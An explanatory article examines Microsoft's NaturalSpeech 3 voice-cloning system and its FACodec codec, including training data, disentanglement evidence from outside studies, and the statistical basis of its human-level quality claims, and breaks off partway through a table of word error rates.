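# Microsoft's NaturalSpeech 3: voice cloning with a factorized codec, its quality claims and its partial release

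## Voice cloning and the March 2024 publication

NaturalSpeech 3 is a text-to-speech system that researchers at Microsoft and five universities described in March 2024. It takes a written text and a recording of someone speaking, and produces audio of the text in that person's voice. In the main published test, the recordings were three seconds long. The system can copy the voice of a speaker who was not in its training data, without further training.

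Text-to-speech turns writing into intelligible, natural-sounding speech. Traditional systems learned from small collections of studio recordings and did badly on any voice outside them. Zero-shot voice cloning removes that limit. "Zero-shot" means that the system has not trained on examples of the speaker it imitates. It works instead from a short recording of that speaker, called the prompt.

In an example from the project's demo page, the prompt is a recording of an actor saying "Dogs are sitting by the door," and the text to be spoken is "Kids are talking by the door." Both sentences come from RAVDESS, a set of recordings of 24 professional actors speaking in eight emotions. *NaturalSpeech 3* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used RAVDESS as one of its two main tests.

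Suppose one actor says the line about the kids calmly and then angrily. The prosody (pitch, rhythm and stress) changes, but the words stay the same, and so does the timbre, the lasting quality of a voice that makes a speaker recognisable. If a different actor says the line calmly, the timbre changes. A cloning system takes the words from the text and the timbre from the prompt. Prosody is harder because the text has no marks for stress or pitch, and the prompt is a recording of another sentence.

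### Codecs and tokens

Digital audio is a long list of numbers. At 24,000 samples a second, a two-second reading of the kids sentence takes 48,000 numbers, each with 65,536 possible values in the usual 16-bit format. Generating them directly is slow and difficult. A neural codec makes the task smaller by using two networks, an encoder that compresses sound into a compact code and a decoder that rebuilds the sound from it. Engineers developed codecs to store and transmit audio, and speech researchers then found that the compact code was also well suited to generation.

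VALL-E, a Microsoft system from January 2023, shows how this works. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. They built it on EnCodec, an existing codec that cuts audio into 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight tokens. Each token is chosen from a codebook, a fixed list of 1,024 entries. The first token is the closest match to the frame in the first codebook. The second encodes the error that remains, the third encodes what remains after that, and so on through the eighth. This method is called residual vector quantization. Two seconds of speech become 150 frames of eight tokens each, or 1,200 tokens, and the data rate drops from 384 kilobits a second to 6.

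### Sim-O and word error rate

Sim-O, a computed score common in voice-cloning papers, measures how closely the generated voice matches the voice in the prompt. A speaker-verification network, trained to tell whether two recordings come from the same person, turns each recording into a vector. Sim-O is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the voices are more alike.

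In practice, similarity scores do not reach 1. Real recordings of the same people averaged 0.68 against the prompts in tests by Ju and colleagues, while Wang and colleagues got 0.754 for pairs of real recordings with a similar network, so scores differ between papers even for human speech. A variant called Sim-R compares the output with a version of the prompt that the codec has compressed and rebuilt. It ignores whatever the codec lost, so it tends to be higher than Sim-O, which uses the original prompt. The 0.58 that Wang and colleagues published for VALL-E is a Sim-R. When Ju and colleagues built their own version of VALL-E, they measured a Sim-R of 0.51 and a Sim-O of 0.47.

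Scores also vary from sentence to sentence. On the demo page, Ju and colleagues list Sim-O scores of 0.69 to 0.81 for four sentences by NaturalSpeech 3. All four are above the system's average of 0.67, so the demo is a somewhat flattering sample.

Word error rate (WER) measures whether the words came through. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and a program compares the transcript with the intended text:

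$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of words replaced by others, *D* the number dropped, *I* the number added, and *N* the number of words in the intended text. If the recogniser returns "Kids are walking by door", it has replaced one of the six intended words and dropped another, so the WER is 33%. Even human speech does not score zero, because the recogniser makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues measured 2.2% on real recordings. A low WER is evidence that the speech is intelligible, but it does not show whose voice it is in or whether it sounds natural.

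### From one studio voice to any voice

In *NaturalSpeech*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe the first version of the system, which had a single voice. They trained it on LJSpeech, a widely used collection of recordings by one speaker. One network compressed the speech into a sequence of vectors, and others learned to predict those vectors from text. Judges who compared its sentences side by side with the real recordings gave it an average of −0.01, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better), and the difference was not statistically significant. This was a strong result, but it didn't show how well the system would handle voices it had never encountered.

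VALL-E went after those voices, using the approach behind text models such as GPT-3. Wang and colleagues treated speech as a language whose words are codec tokens. In the example, the system converts both sentences into phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the dogs recording into tokens. It then continues the token sequence as though the actor had gone on talking. For the first of the eight token layers it works strictly in order:

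$$p(c_1, \dots, c_T \mid x, \tilde{c}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_t \mid c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}, x, \tilde{c})$$

The $c_t$ are the first-layer tokens of the new speech, $x$ is the phoneme sequence, and $\tilde{c}$ are the tokens of the prompt. This step is autoregressive, meaning that each choice depends on all the earlier ones. A second network then fills in the other seven layers one at a time, generating all the frames in a layer at once.

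The prompt strongly affects similarity. When Wang and colleagues withheld its tokens from the first network, similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, even though the second network still received them, while WER stayed at 5.9%. With the prompt, VALL-E beat YourTTS, the best open system they could compare with, on similarity (0.580 against 0.337) and WER (5.9% against 7.7%). But VALL-E sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words. Wang and colleagues attributed these errors to the sequential step, where nothing forces the model to work through the text exactly once.

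Shen, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *NaturalSpeech 2*, attributed this weakness to a trade-off in how many tokens represent each frame of audio. With one token per frame, the sequence is short and easy to generate, but the rebuilt audio is poor. With several, the audio is good, but the sequence is long and early errors carry forward. *NaturalSpeech 2* avoids this trade-off by generating continuous vectors instead of tokens. Its codec represents each frame as one vector, a list of numbers that can take any value, and a diffusion model produces the vectors for the whole sentence together. The model starts from random noise and removes it over 150 steps until plausible speech vectors are left. Separate networks first predict each phoneme's duration and pitch, which keeps the speech aligned with the text.

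That design also had drawbacks. *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a rival system from Meta, pointed out that those predictors return only one set of durations and pitches for a given prompt and text. A person can say the same sentence, such as "Kids are talking by the door", with many different timings and pitches.

Shen and colleagues reported that NaturalSpeech 2 matched or exceeded the naturalness of real recordings on LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook speech. Eleven months later Ju and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on NaturalSpeech 2, described the results of large speech systems, including that one, as "not satisfactory" in quality, similarity and prosody. This is a reason to look closely at the evidence for each claim of parity with real recordings, though I would not read much bad faith into it, since every paper in a fast-moving field has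 to explain why it was needed.

### The problem with ordinary tokens

In the new paper, Ju and colleagues argued that codec tokens mix different kinds of information. Residual quantization sorts information by the size of the correction, from coarse to fine, rather than by kind. In a frame from the middle of the word "talking", for example, the first token reflects the vowel, the pitch and the actor's voice together, and the later tokens refine the same mixture. A model that generates such tokens has to learn how these attributes combine. The researchers proposed separating the attributes first with a new codec, FACodec, then generating most of them one after another and taking the timbre straight from the prompt.

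Mixed tokens do have an advantage. They carry the room and the mood along with the voice, so VALL-E could reproduce the echo in a prompt recording, or the speaker's anger, without anyone labelling either. Wang and colleagues expected larger models and more data to "almost" solve the task with VALL-E's approach. NaturalSpeech 3 tries to improve the representation instead. Its main version was trained on the same audiobook collection as VALL-E, so an advantage over VALL-E can't come from a better choice of recordings, though it could still come from the change in how the system generates speech. The two approaches can also be combined, as the demo page reports better results from scaling NaturalSpeech 3 up to a billion parameters and 200,000 hours of speech.

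### Publication

The NaturalSpeech 3 paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 5 March 2024, with a demo page of audio samples. It has 19 authors, from Microsoft Research Asia and Microsoft Azure Speech, the University of Science and Technology of China, the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, Zhejiang University, the University of Tokyo and Peking University. Xu Tan of Microsoft was a corresponding author on all three NaturalSpeech papers. Four VALL-E authors also worked on NaturalSpeech 3, so the two teams were overlapping groups within Microsoft more than competitors.

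Ju and colleagues presented the work that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna, where a small share of accepted papers, including theirs, received oral slots. The proceedings version differs in places from the preprint. For example, its abstract no longer mentions the scaling result.

The team released FACodec's code and a checkpoint, a file of trained weights that others can run. It did not release the full system, which turns text into cloned speech.

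Microsoft also continued its other line of work, which generates codec tokens with a language model. In June 2024, *VALL-E 2* (2024) presented its model as the first zero-shot system to reach human parity. Three months earlier, Ju and colleagues had announced human-level quality on LibriSpeech, also as a first.

### Training data

Microsoft trained the main version of NaturalSpeech 3 on Libri-Light, which Kahn, Rivière and colleagues (2019) assembled for speech recognition research. It consists of English audiobooks from LibriVox, whose volunteers read books aloud and give the recordings away. The full set has about 60,000 hours of speech from 7,439 speakers. Earlier text-to-speech systems were typically trained on 600 hours or less.

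Kahn and colleagues left out every speaker who appears in the development and test portions of LibriSpeech. This makes the "zero-shot" label checkable, because the system did not train on the voices of the 40 speakers in the LibriSpeech test. Those speakers are still audiobook readers, though, recorded in much the same way as the training voices.

Libri-Light comes without transcripts. Ju and colleagues produced them with an internal Microsoft speech recogniser and used another internal tool to find when each phoneme starts and ends. An outside group can download the same audio but would have to use its own tools for both steps.

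The system speaks only English. Its range of voices is narrower than 7,000 speakers might suggest, because nearly everyone in the collection is reading a book aloud, and people speak differently when they argue or chat on the phone. The range of accents is also limited. Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on the same collection and tested it on LibriSpeech and on VCTK, a set of speakers with varied accents. Listeners rated how much each voice resembled the real speaker's on a scale from 1 to 5. VALL-E scored 0.12 points below real recordings on LibriSpeech (4.38 against 4.5) and 0.48 below on VCTK (3.81 against 4.29). NaturalSpeech 3 may well have a similar weakness, but its published text-to-speech tests used audiobook readers and North American actors, so they can't show how large it is.

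More varied data would help with at least the language limit. Le and colleagues trained a version of Voicebox on 50,000 hours of audiobooks in six languages, and it could take a prompt in one language and speak in another, with an average WER of 5.2%. Doing the same with NaturalSpeech 3 would also require phoneme labels for the speech in each added language, because FACodec needs them for training.

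## FACodec: separating a speaker's voice from the words

FACodec is the neural codec inside NaturalSpeech 3. It factorizes speech, which means it stores a recording as four separate attributes: content (the speech sounds that make up the words), prosody, timbre, and acoustic detail, which is roughly everything the other three leave out.

Residual vector quantization, the method in EnCodec, also gives each frame several tokens, but every layer mixes the attributes. *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) measured how much information about each attribute is in the layers of SpeechTokenizer, a residual codec whose first layer is also trained to imitate a separate speech model. Even with that extra training, pitch, speaker identity and words remained entangled.

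FACodec has a separate quantizer for each attribute except timbre, which has its own vector. Ju and colleagues point out that this layout does not guarantee disentanglement, which means it may not fully keep information about one attribute out of the others. For example, if someone replaces the prosody tokens from an angry reading of "Kids are talking by the door" with those from a calm one and the result still sounds angry, the codec has factorized the speech but left some of the anger in the other attributes.

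### From waveform to tokens

The encoder is a stack of convolutional layers that turns every 200 audio samples into one vector. FACodec works at 16,000 samples a second, so it produces 80 frames a second, each covering 12.5 milliseconds. For every frame, the quantizers produce one prosody token, two content tokens and three detail tokens, each from its own codebook of 1,024 entries.

For timbre, a separate network called the timbre extractor turns the encoder's output for the whole recording into a single vector. This vector doesn't vary over time, which suits timbre because it stays the same throughout the recording.

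To rebuild the sound, FACodec adds the prosody, content and detail vectors for each frame and then applies the timbre vector $h_t$ through conditional layer normalization:

$$z = \gamma(h_t) \odot \text{LayerNorm}(z_p + z_c + z_d) + \beta(h_t)$$

The learned functions $\gamma$ and $\beta$ turn the timbre vector into a scale and a shift that are the same for every frame. A decoder then converts the result into audio. It has the encoder's structure in reverse, but many more parameters.

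At 80 frames a second and six tokens a frame, a three-second prompt has 240 frames and 1,440 tokens. Each token is one of 1,024 codebook entries, which takes ten bits to encode, so the data rate is 80 × 6 × 10 = 4,800 bits a second, or 4.8 kbps.

| Attribute | Codebooks | Tokens in three seconds | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosody | 1 | 240 | 0.8 kbps |
| Content | 2 | 480 | 1.6 kbps |
| Acoustic detail | 3 | 720 | 2.4 kbps |
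| Total | 6 | 1,440 | 4.8 kbps |

The total leaves out the timbre vector. Huang, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), who compared FACodec with their own codec in *Kanade*, count the vector as 256 numbers of 32 bits each, or 8,192 bits. For a three-second prompt, the tokens take 14,400 bits, so the vector makes up more than a third of the combined size. Its share is negligible in a long recording.

### Four techniques for keeping attributes apart

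Ju and colleagues trained FACodec on Libri-Light for 800,000 steps, with 256 one-second clips per step. This is about 57,000 hours of audio, close to one pass through the collection. Training for accurate reconstruction alone would not control where the codec stores each kind of information, so they added four techniques to do this.

One method is an information bottleneck. FACodec projects the encoder's vector into eight dimensions, selects a token, and then expands the result. A token still carries at most ten bits, but the codebook entries can differ in fewer ways, which leaves less room for information that should be encoded elsewhere.

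A bottleneck may not be enough to separate a speaker's voice from the words. The earlier codec in *Disentangled Feature Learning for Real-Time Neural Speech Coding* (2022) relied on quantization alone, which worked well at 256 bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, the codes still held some information about the speaker, and removing it took a further normalization step. FACodec's tokens run at almost 5,000 bits a second.

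Supervision tells each part of the codec what to keep. During training, small networks have to predict the pitch of each frame from the prosody tokens, the phoneme from the content tokens and the speaker's identity from the timbre vector. The pitch target is normalized:

$$\tilde{f} = \frac{f - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $f$ is the measured pitch, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the same recording, the target describes how the pitch rises and falls but not the speaker's usual pitch, which is part of what makes a voice recognisable.

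Supervision rewards the content tokens for holding phonemes, but it doesn't penalise them for holding pitch as well. Gradient reversal adds that penalty. A classifier learns to predict pitch from the content tokens, and its own weights change in the usual way to reduce its error. When the error signal passes back into the codec, the training program flips its sign, so the codec's weights $\theta$ change in the direction that makes the classifier worse:

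$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( \frac{\partial L_{\text{codec}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{classifier}}}{\partial \theta} \right)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reversed signal. Ju and colleagues used this method to push pitch out of content, phonemes out of prosody, and both out of acoustic detail. They also applied it to the sum of all three to push out the speaker's identity. They gave the phoneme and pitch reversals a weight of 5 and the speaker reversal a weight of 1. Different kinds of loss naturally differ in size, so the lower weight doesn't prove that the pressure against speaker information was weak. More generally, gradient reversal hides information only from the classifier used in training, so a stronger classifier may still find it.

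Acoustic detail has half of all the tokens and no labels of its own, and Ju and colleagues found that the codec tended to put words and prosody there. Their fourth technique, detail dropout, masks the detail tokens at random during training, which forces the decoder to produce speech from content, prosody and timbre alone. The decoder can then use detail to improve the sound without depending on it for the words.

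The evidence for gradient reversal is informal. Ju and colleagues trained a version of FACodec that didn't apply the phoneme and pitch reversals to acoustic detail, then rebuilt speech from only the detail tokens and the timbre vector. They could hear parts of the words and some pitch changes, but they gave no score for this.

### Reconstruction

FACodec also has to rebuild speech that sounds good. Ju and colleagues compared it with three residual codecs, EnCodec, SoundStream and DAC. PESQ estimates how listeners would rate the quality, STOI estimates intelligibility on a scale with a maximum of 1, and MCD measures the distance between the original and rebuilt spectra, so a lower MCD is better.

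| Codec | Data rate | PESQ | STOI | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 6.0 kbps | 3.28 | 0.94 | 2.70 |
| DAC | 4.5 kbps | 3.52 | 0.95 | 2.65 |
| SoundStream | 4.8 kbps | 3.03 | 0.90 | 3.38 |
| SoundStream | 9.6 kbps | 3.45 | 0.94 | 2.76 |
| FACodec | 4.8 kbps | 3.47 | 0.95 | 2.59 |
| FACodec without detail | 2.4 kbps | 3.09 | 0.92 | 3.12 |

FACodec clearly outperforms SoundStream at the same bitrate and roughly matches SoundStream running at double the bitrate. However, the team tested its own reproduction of SoundStream, and DAC has a slightly better PESQ at a slightly lower bitrate. EnCodec and DAC also handle music and other sounds, while FACodec specialises in speech. These results suggest that factorization reduced sound quality little, if at all.

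Huang and colleagues independently reached a similar result. They measured a WER of 2.1% on LibriSpeech recordings that FACodec had compressed and rebuilt, against 1.9% for the originals. Listeners scored the rebuilt speech 81.4 out of 100 and the originals 78.0, with overlapping confidence intervals. Without the detail tokens, WER rose only to 2.4%, but a computed naturalness score fell from 4.11 to 3.62. The detail tokens therefore mostly add sound quality, as Ju and colleagues intended.

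### Voice conversion

Voice conversion changes the speaker of an existing recording while keeping the words. With FACodec it takes no extra training. To make actor B say actor A's line about the kids, one encodes both actors' recordings, keeps all of A's tokens, and replaces A's timbre vector with B's:

$$\hat{x} = D(z_p^A, z_c^A, z_d^A, h_t^B)$$

where $D$ is the decoder. This is a direct test of disentanglement. If A's tokens still hold A's voice, the result will sound like a mixture of the two actors.

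Ju and colleagues ran the test on VCTK. FACodec scored 0.86 on Sim-O and 3.46% on WER, against a WER of 3.25% for real recordings. UniAudio, the best of the four earlier systems they listed, scored 0.87 and 4.80%. YourTTS scored 0.72 and 10.1%. This test used a different speaker network from the one used for NaturalSpeech 3's text-to-speech scores, so the 0.86 can't be compared with the 0.67 for generated speech.

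Removing the eight-dimensional bottleneck lowered Sim-O to 0.73 and made the converted voice sound partway between the two speakers. This is the best evidence in the paper that one of the four techniques improves the separation of timbre.

It is harder to judge how complete the separation is. The published results don't include a Sim-O score for two real recordings of the same VCTK speaker, which would show how high the score could go, or for the source recordings before conversion, which would show the starting score.

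### Outside tests of disentanglement

The most favourable outside result comes from a paper on music. Lemercier, Rouard and colleagues (2024), in *An Independence-promoting Loss for Music Generation with Language Models*, measured the mutual information between each codebook and all the others in several codecs. Mutual information is the amount that one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

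The measure is zero when two sets of tokens are independent. On LibriSpeech, FACodec's tokens were better separated than those of the other two speech codecs compared, SpeechTokenizer and EnCodec. FACodec's prosody and content tokens still overlapped noticeably, but its other pairs shared very little.

Huang and colleagues found a similar overlap with a different method. They trained a small network to predict normalized pitch from FACodec's first layer of content tokens, and its predictions correlated with the actual pitch at 0.64. Some correlation is unavoidable because intonation is partly predictable from the words. Even tokens from a simple clustering method that discards much of the prosody gave a correlation of 0.50 to 0.53. FACodec's higher correlation suggests that gradient reversal left some pitch information in the content tokens.

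FACodec does worse on the speaker's voice, which neither of these tests measures. Huang and colleagues converted 1,000 pairs of VCTK recordings and used a speaker-verification network to distinguish the converted speech from real recordings of the target speaker. They reported the equal error rate, which is the network's error rate when it is as likely to accept a fake as to reject real speech. A rate of 50% would mean the network could not tell them apart. FACodec reached 15.2%, while three specialised conversion systems reached 29% to 31% and the faster of the two Kanade versions reached 30.7%.

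Listeners' ratings agreed with the network's results. When asked whether each sample sounded like the same person as the reference, listeners gave FACodec 62.6 out of 100, real recordings 74.5 and Kanade about 77. FACodec did keep the words (0.7% WER) and followed the source's pitch more closely than any other system in the comparison. Huang and colleagues class it with the codecs that transfer timbre poorly, and report that conversions by these codecs often mixed male and female qualities.

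They then tested directly for speaker identity by training one network to identify speakers from FACodec's tokens, apparently all six streams together, and another to do so from the timbre vector. The recordings came from VoxCeleb1, a standard collection for speaker recognition. Accuracy was 76.8% from the tokens and 0.3% from the timbre vector. For the same version of Kanade, it was 0.3% from the tokens and 78.6% from the vector. The researchers were promoting their own codec, but a gap this large is hard to explain by a biased choice of test.

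The timbre vector holds some information about the speaker. In a related task, deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, it gave an error rate of 37%, which is better than chance. Ju and colleagues describe training the vector to identify speakers, but their formula for the total loss has no term for that task. The missing term may help explain the vector's weakness, or it could be a slip in the write-up.

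Codebooks can leak a lot of information about a speaker's identity even when the mutual information between them is low. Picking one speaker out of a thousand takes about ten bits, or roughly 0.04 bits per frame over the 240 frames of a three-second clip. The six tokens in each frame can carry 60 bits. Such a small amount would be hard to detect by comparing individual tokens, but a network that processes the whole clip could combine it across frames.

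*Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict this. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on each FACodec attribute, using recordings of 24 speakers from Mozilla's Common Voice. The classifiers identified the speaker with 2% accuracy from content, prosody or detail and 4% from timbre, while guessing would give 4%. They could not recover the words from the content vectors either, with a word error rate of 100%. Mohebbi and colleagues concluded that nobody had properly evaluated the disentanglement. They also objected to testing the content tokens by transcribing rebuilt speech, because the speech recogniser affects the score.

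That objection is reasonable, but their own test was probably too weak to show what the tokens contain. A linear classifier that has to spell English words from isolated frames can get nearly every word wrong even when the phonemes are there. Huang and colleagues used a test that needs no trained classifier. It checks whether a recording of "bag", for example, is closer to another "bag" than to "beg". FACodec's first content layer failed only 4.4% of the time when all the recordings came from one speaker and 5.9% across speakers, so the phonemes are clearly present. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the tokens also contain the speaker's identity.

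Prosody stood out in the linear results, predicting the speaker's gender with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. *FreeCodec* (2024), a paper on another codec that separates attributes, also concluded that prosody keeps some characteristics of the speaker. There may be no clean boundary between prosody and speaker identity. People differ in their habits of pitch and rhythm as well as in timbre, so removing every trace of the speaker would probably remove some of the prosody too.

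Lower data rates seem to help separate voice from words. *FreeCodec* reports better speaker similarity in conversion at 0.45 kbps than FACodec achieved at 2.4 kbps, and the two versions of Kanade run at 0.17 and 0.34 kbps. Lower rates also reduce fidelity. Listeners scored speech rebuilt by Kanade at about 75, compared with 81.4 for FACodec. Other factors matter too, since TiCodec, another codec designed to separate speaker from content, transferred timbre badly even at 0.75 kbps.

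The leak matters less for NaturalSpeech 3 than for voice conversion. When the system clones a voice, the prompt supplies both the timbre vector and the example tokens, so any speaker information in those tokens comes from the person being cloned. But the leak weakens the explanation that the system doesn't need to generate timbre, because the generated tokens may carry part of the voice.

### Versions and measures

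Some of the disagreement over conversion may come from researchers using different files. The public release of *FACodec* is part of Amphion, an open-source audio toolkit. Its model card recommends conversion with either a second version of the codec (V2) or a separate "redecoder". The instructions for both drop the detail tokens, which Ju and colleagues kept in their published method. Huang and colleagues link to the Amphion code without naming the files they ran, and neither Mohebbi and colleagues nor Lemercier and colleagues identify a version.

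Dropping the detail tokens helps a little. It raised the equal error rate in Huang and colleagues' test from 15.2% to 18.6%, still well short of the specialised systems. The redecoder uses tokens from the original encoder, so it receives any speaker information they contain, although a decoder trained for conversion could learn to ignore it. V2 extracts prosody separately from the waveform, and its tokens may leak less. If Huang and colleagues used the original files, their conversion result may understate what the release can do.

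The measures also differ. Ju and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both used VCTK and the same speaker network, but Sim-O is an average similarity, while the equal error rate depends on whether converted speech scores lower than real speech. If real recordings of a target speaker nearly always scored above 0.9, a conversion averaging 0.86 would be close to the target but still easy to detect. Both results can therefore be correct. FACodec brings a voice much closer to the target but leaves enough of the original speaker for a network, and often a listener, to detect.

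## Generating speech and the claim of human-level quality

NaturalSpeech 3 generates FACodec tokens one attribute at a time, then passes them to FACodec's decoder. Suppose the text is "Kids are talking by the door" and the prompt is the actor's line about the dogs. FACodec encodes the prompt, and another tool turns the text into phonemes. The system then takes four steps.

1. **Duration.** It chooses a whole number of frames for each phoneme. Nine frames for the vowel in "kids" would make it last 112.5 milliseconds. It then repeats each phoneme for that number of frames, so the text is as long as the speech will be.
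2. **Prosody.** It generates one prosody token per frame from the stretched phonemes.
3. **Content.** It generates the content tokens from the phonemes and the new prosody.
4. **Acoustic detail.** It generates the detail tokens from all of the above.

There is no step for timbre. The prompt's timbre vector goes straight to the decoder.

Duration has to come first because the later steps fill in all the frames of a sentence together, so the number of frames must already be set. Ju and colleagues put detail last based on intuition and reported no test of other orders. Each step receives the matching part of the prompt, so a user can take the speaking speed from one recording and the timbre from another.

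Unlike NaturalSpeech 2, NaturalSpeech 3 samples its durations, so the same sentence can come out with different timings. An extra step helps with this by first generating one prosody token per phoneme. When Ju and colleagues removed that step, WER rose from 1.94% to 2.49%. When they withheld the prompt's durations, WER rose to 2.83% and Sim-O fell from 0.67 to 0.61.

### Filling in the hidden tokens

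All the steps use masked diffusion. During training, the program hides a random share of the tokens in a real recording, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. The share depends on a time $t$ between 0 and $T$:

$$\sigma(t) = \sin\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right)$$

At $t = T$ every token is hidden, and at $t = 0$ none is. The training loss counts only the hidden tokens:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid X_t, X^p, C)$$

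Here $m_i$ is 1 if token $x_i$ is hidden and 0 if it is visible, $X_t$ is the partly hidden sequence, $X^p$ is the prompt's token sequence, and $C$ is the output of the earlier steps.

Generation runs the process backwards in four rounds. In each round the model predicts all the hidden tokens at once, keeps the predictions it gives the highest probability, and hides the others again. The schedule sets how many stay hidden. For 400 prosody tokens, which cover five seconds of speech, it works out like this:

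| Round | $\sigma$ at end of round | Tokens still hidden | Newly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 369 | 31 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 282 | 87 |
| 3 | 0.383 | 153 | 129 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 153 |

Once the system keeps a token, that token stays fixed. The first round fixes only 31 tokens because the model has no neighbouring tokens to use yet; by the last round it has 247. The system adds random noise before ranking the predictions, so it doesn't keep them strictly in order of confidence. VALL-E would need 375 sequential predictions for the first token layer of the same clip.

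### Prompt guidance and speed

A model like this can drift towards an average voice and pay too little attention to the prompt. Ju and colleagues counter this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. They left out the prompt in 15% of training cases, so the model also learned to generate without one. During generation it runs twice, with and without the prompt, and the system exaggerates the difference:

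$$g = g_{\text{with}} + \alpha\,(g_{\text{with}} - g_{\text{without}})$$

The $g$ values are the model's raw scores for each possible token, and $\alpha$ is 1. Suppose one token scores 3.0 with the prompt and 2.0 without it, while another scores 3.2 with the prompt and 3.4 without it. The guided scores are 4.0 and 3.0, so the token whose score the prompt raised now ranks higher. A final rescaling restores the original spread of the scores. Without guidance, but with the same computation, Sim-O fell from 0.67 to 0.64 and WER did not change.

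Guidance doubles the number of passes through the network. FACodec's six token sequences each take four rounds of two passes, or 48 passes in all. The phoneme-level prosody step takes another eight, and duration takes four because it runs without guidance, which brings the total to 60.

On one V100 graphics card, this took 0.30 seconds per second of speech, compared with 4.52 for the team's version of VALL-E. Cutting every step to a single round reduced the total to 15 passes and the time to 0.07 seconds. Sim-O barely changed, at 0.66, but UTMOS, a computed estimate of how listeners would rate the quality, fell from 4.30 to 4.01.

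### What "human-level" means

Claims about naturalness are based mainly on two kinds of listener score. For the comparative mean opinion score (CMOS), which was also used for the first NaturalSpeech system, judges compare samples side by side on a scale from −3 to 3. For the similarity mean opinion score (SMOS), they rate from 1 to 5 how closely a sample resembles the prompt.

In the first NaturalSpeech paper, Tan and colleagues defined a system as having "human-level quality" on a given test set if listeners' scores for its speech show no statistically significant difference from their scores for the corresponding recordings. They added that this does not mean the system can surpass or replace people. Their guidelines call for at least 50 sentences, more than 20 native-speaking judges for each, an average CMOS close to zero, and a p-value above 0.05 on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. That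 test ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance out.

Tan and colleagues' own system scored −0.01 against recordings of a human speaker, in a test of 50 sentences with 20 judges each (p = 0.69). The judges excluded recordings with strange rhythms. When the researchers left those in, the system scored 0.09 higher than the human speaker, so the result depends partly on the quality of the recordings.

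The minimum sizes are meant to address a weakness in the definition, since a small test finds few significant differences. VITS, an earlier system, scored −0.19 in the same paper, a clearly significant difference with about 1,000 ratings (p = 0.0003). A rough calculation suggests that with 240 ratings the p-value would have been about 0.08, and VITS would have passed.

### The NaturalSpeech 3 listening test

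The NaturalSpeech 3 test was about that small. Twelve native speakers compared 20 LibriSpeech sentences for naturalness, for a total of 240 ratings if everyone scored every sentence. They rated only ten sentences for similarity. Ju and colleagues set their own system at zero on CMOS, so the recordings' score of +0.08 means listeners slightly preferred the recordings.

| System | Source of samples | Sim-O | CMOS | SMOS |
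|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | LibriSpeech | 0.68 | +0.08 | 3.85 |
| NaturalSpeech 3 | Ju and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.00 | 4.01 |
| NaturalSpeech 2 | its own team | 0.55 | −0.18 | 3.65 |
| Voicebox | its own team | 0.64 | −0.23 | 3.69 |
| Voicebox | rebuilt by Ju and colleagues | 0.48 | −0.32 | 3.52 |
| StyleTTS 2 | public checkpoint | 0.38 | −0.21 | 3.07 |
| VALL-E | rebuilt by Ju and colleagues | 0.47 | −0.60 | 3.46 |

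A significance test on 240 ratings would probably not have detected a gap as small as 0.08. But Ju and colleagues reported neither a test nor confidence intervals, so they did not show that NaturalSpeech 3 meets the definition of human-level quality that several of them had helped write two years earlier.

In an arXiv version from before FACodec's release, Ju and colleagues claimed "comparable or better speech quality" relative to the recordings but did not call the result human-level. In the ICML version, they added a subsection concluding that the system reached human-level quality on LibriSpeech "for the first time". The listening scores are the same in both versions. They based the conclusion partly on UTMOS, a computed measure on which NaturalSpeech 3 scored 4.30 and the recordings 4.14. The human judges slightly preferred the recordings, and Tan and colleagues had argued for relying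 on listeners because computed measures are a poor guide to perceived quality.

An earlier claim of parity gives reason for caution. Shen and colleagues also used 20 sentences, found the recordings ahead of NaturalSpeech 2 by 0.04, and called the two on par. In the newer test, NaturalSpeech 2 was 0.18 behind NaturalSpeech 3, which was 0.08 behind the recordings. Adding CMOS gaps is only approximate, but it puts NaturalSpeech 2 about 0.26 behind the recordings, a larger gap than the one that ruled out VITS.

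NaturalSpeech 3 scored higher than real recordings for similarity to the speaker (an SMOS of 4.01 against 3.85). The recordings were of the same person reading other sentences, perhaps in a different mood or further from the microphone, so a system that closely copies the three-second prompt can sound more like it than they do. The higher SMOS is therefore good evidence of imitation, but it doesn't show that the system captures the person's voice better than a recording.

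The lead over rival systems is fairly convincing on naturalness, but its size is harder to judge on similarity. Voicebox's Sim-O was 0.64 in samples from Meta and 0.48 in the version that Ju and colleagues rebuilt, so NaturalSpeech 3's advantage is 0.03 over the first and 0.19 over the second. Meta used a different 60,000-hour collection, so the rebuilt version's lower score could come from the data or from an imperfect rebuild. The VALL-E comparison has the same problem, since the rebuilt version used SoundStream tokens instead of EnCodec's.

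### The intelligibility claim

The claim about word error rate (WER) changed the most between the two versions. Both report results for 40 LibriSpeech sentences, one from each speaker, and the ICML version adds results for a set of 1,205.

| Test | Recordings | NaturalSpeech 3 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv version, 40 sentences | 1.94% | 1.81% |
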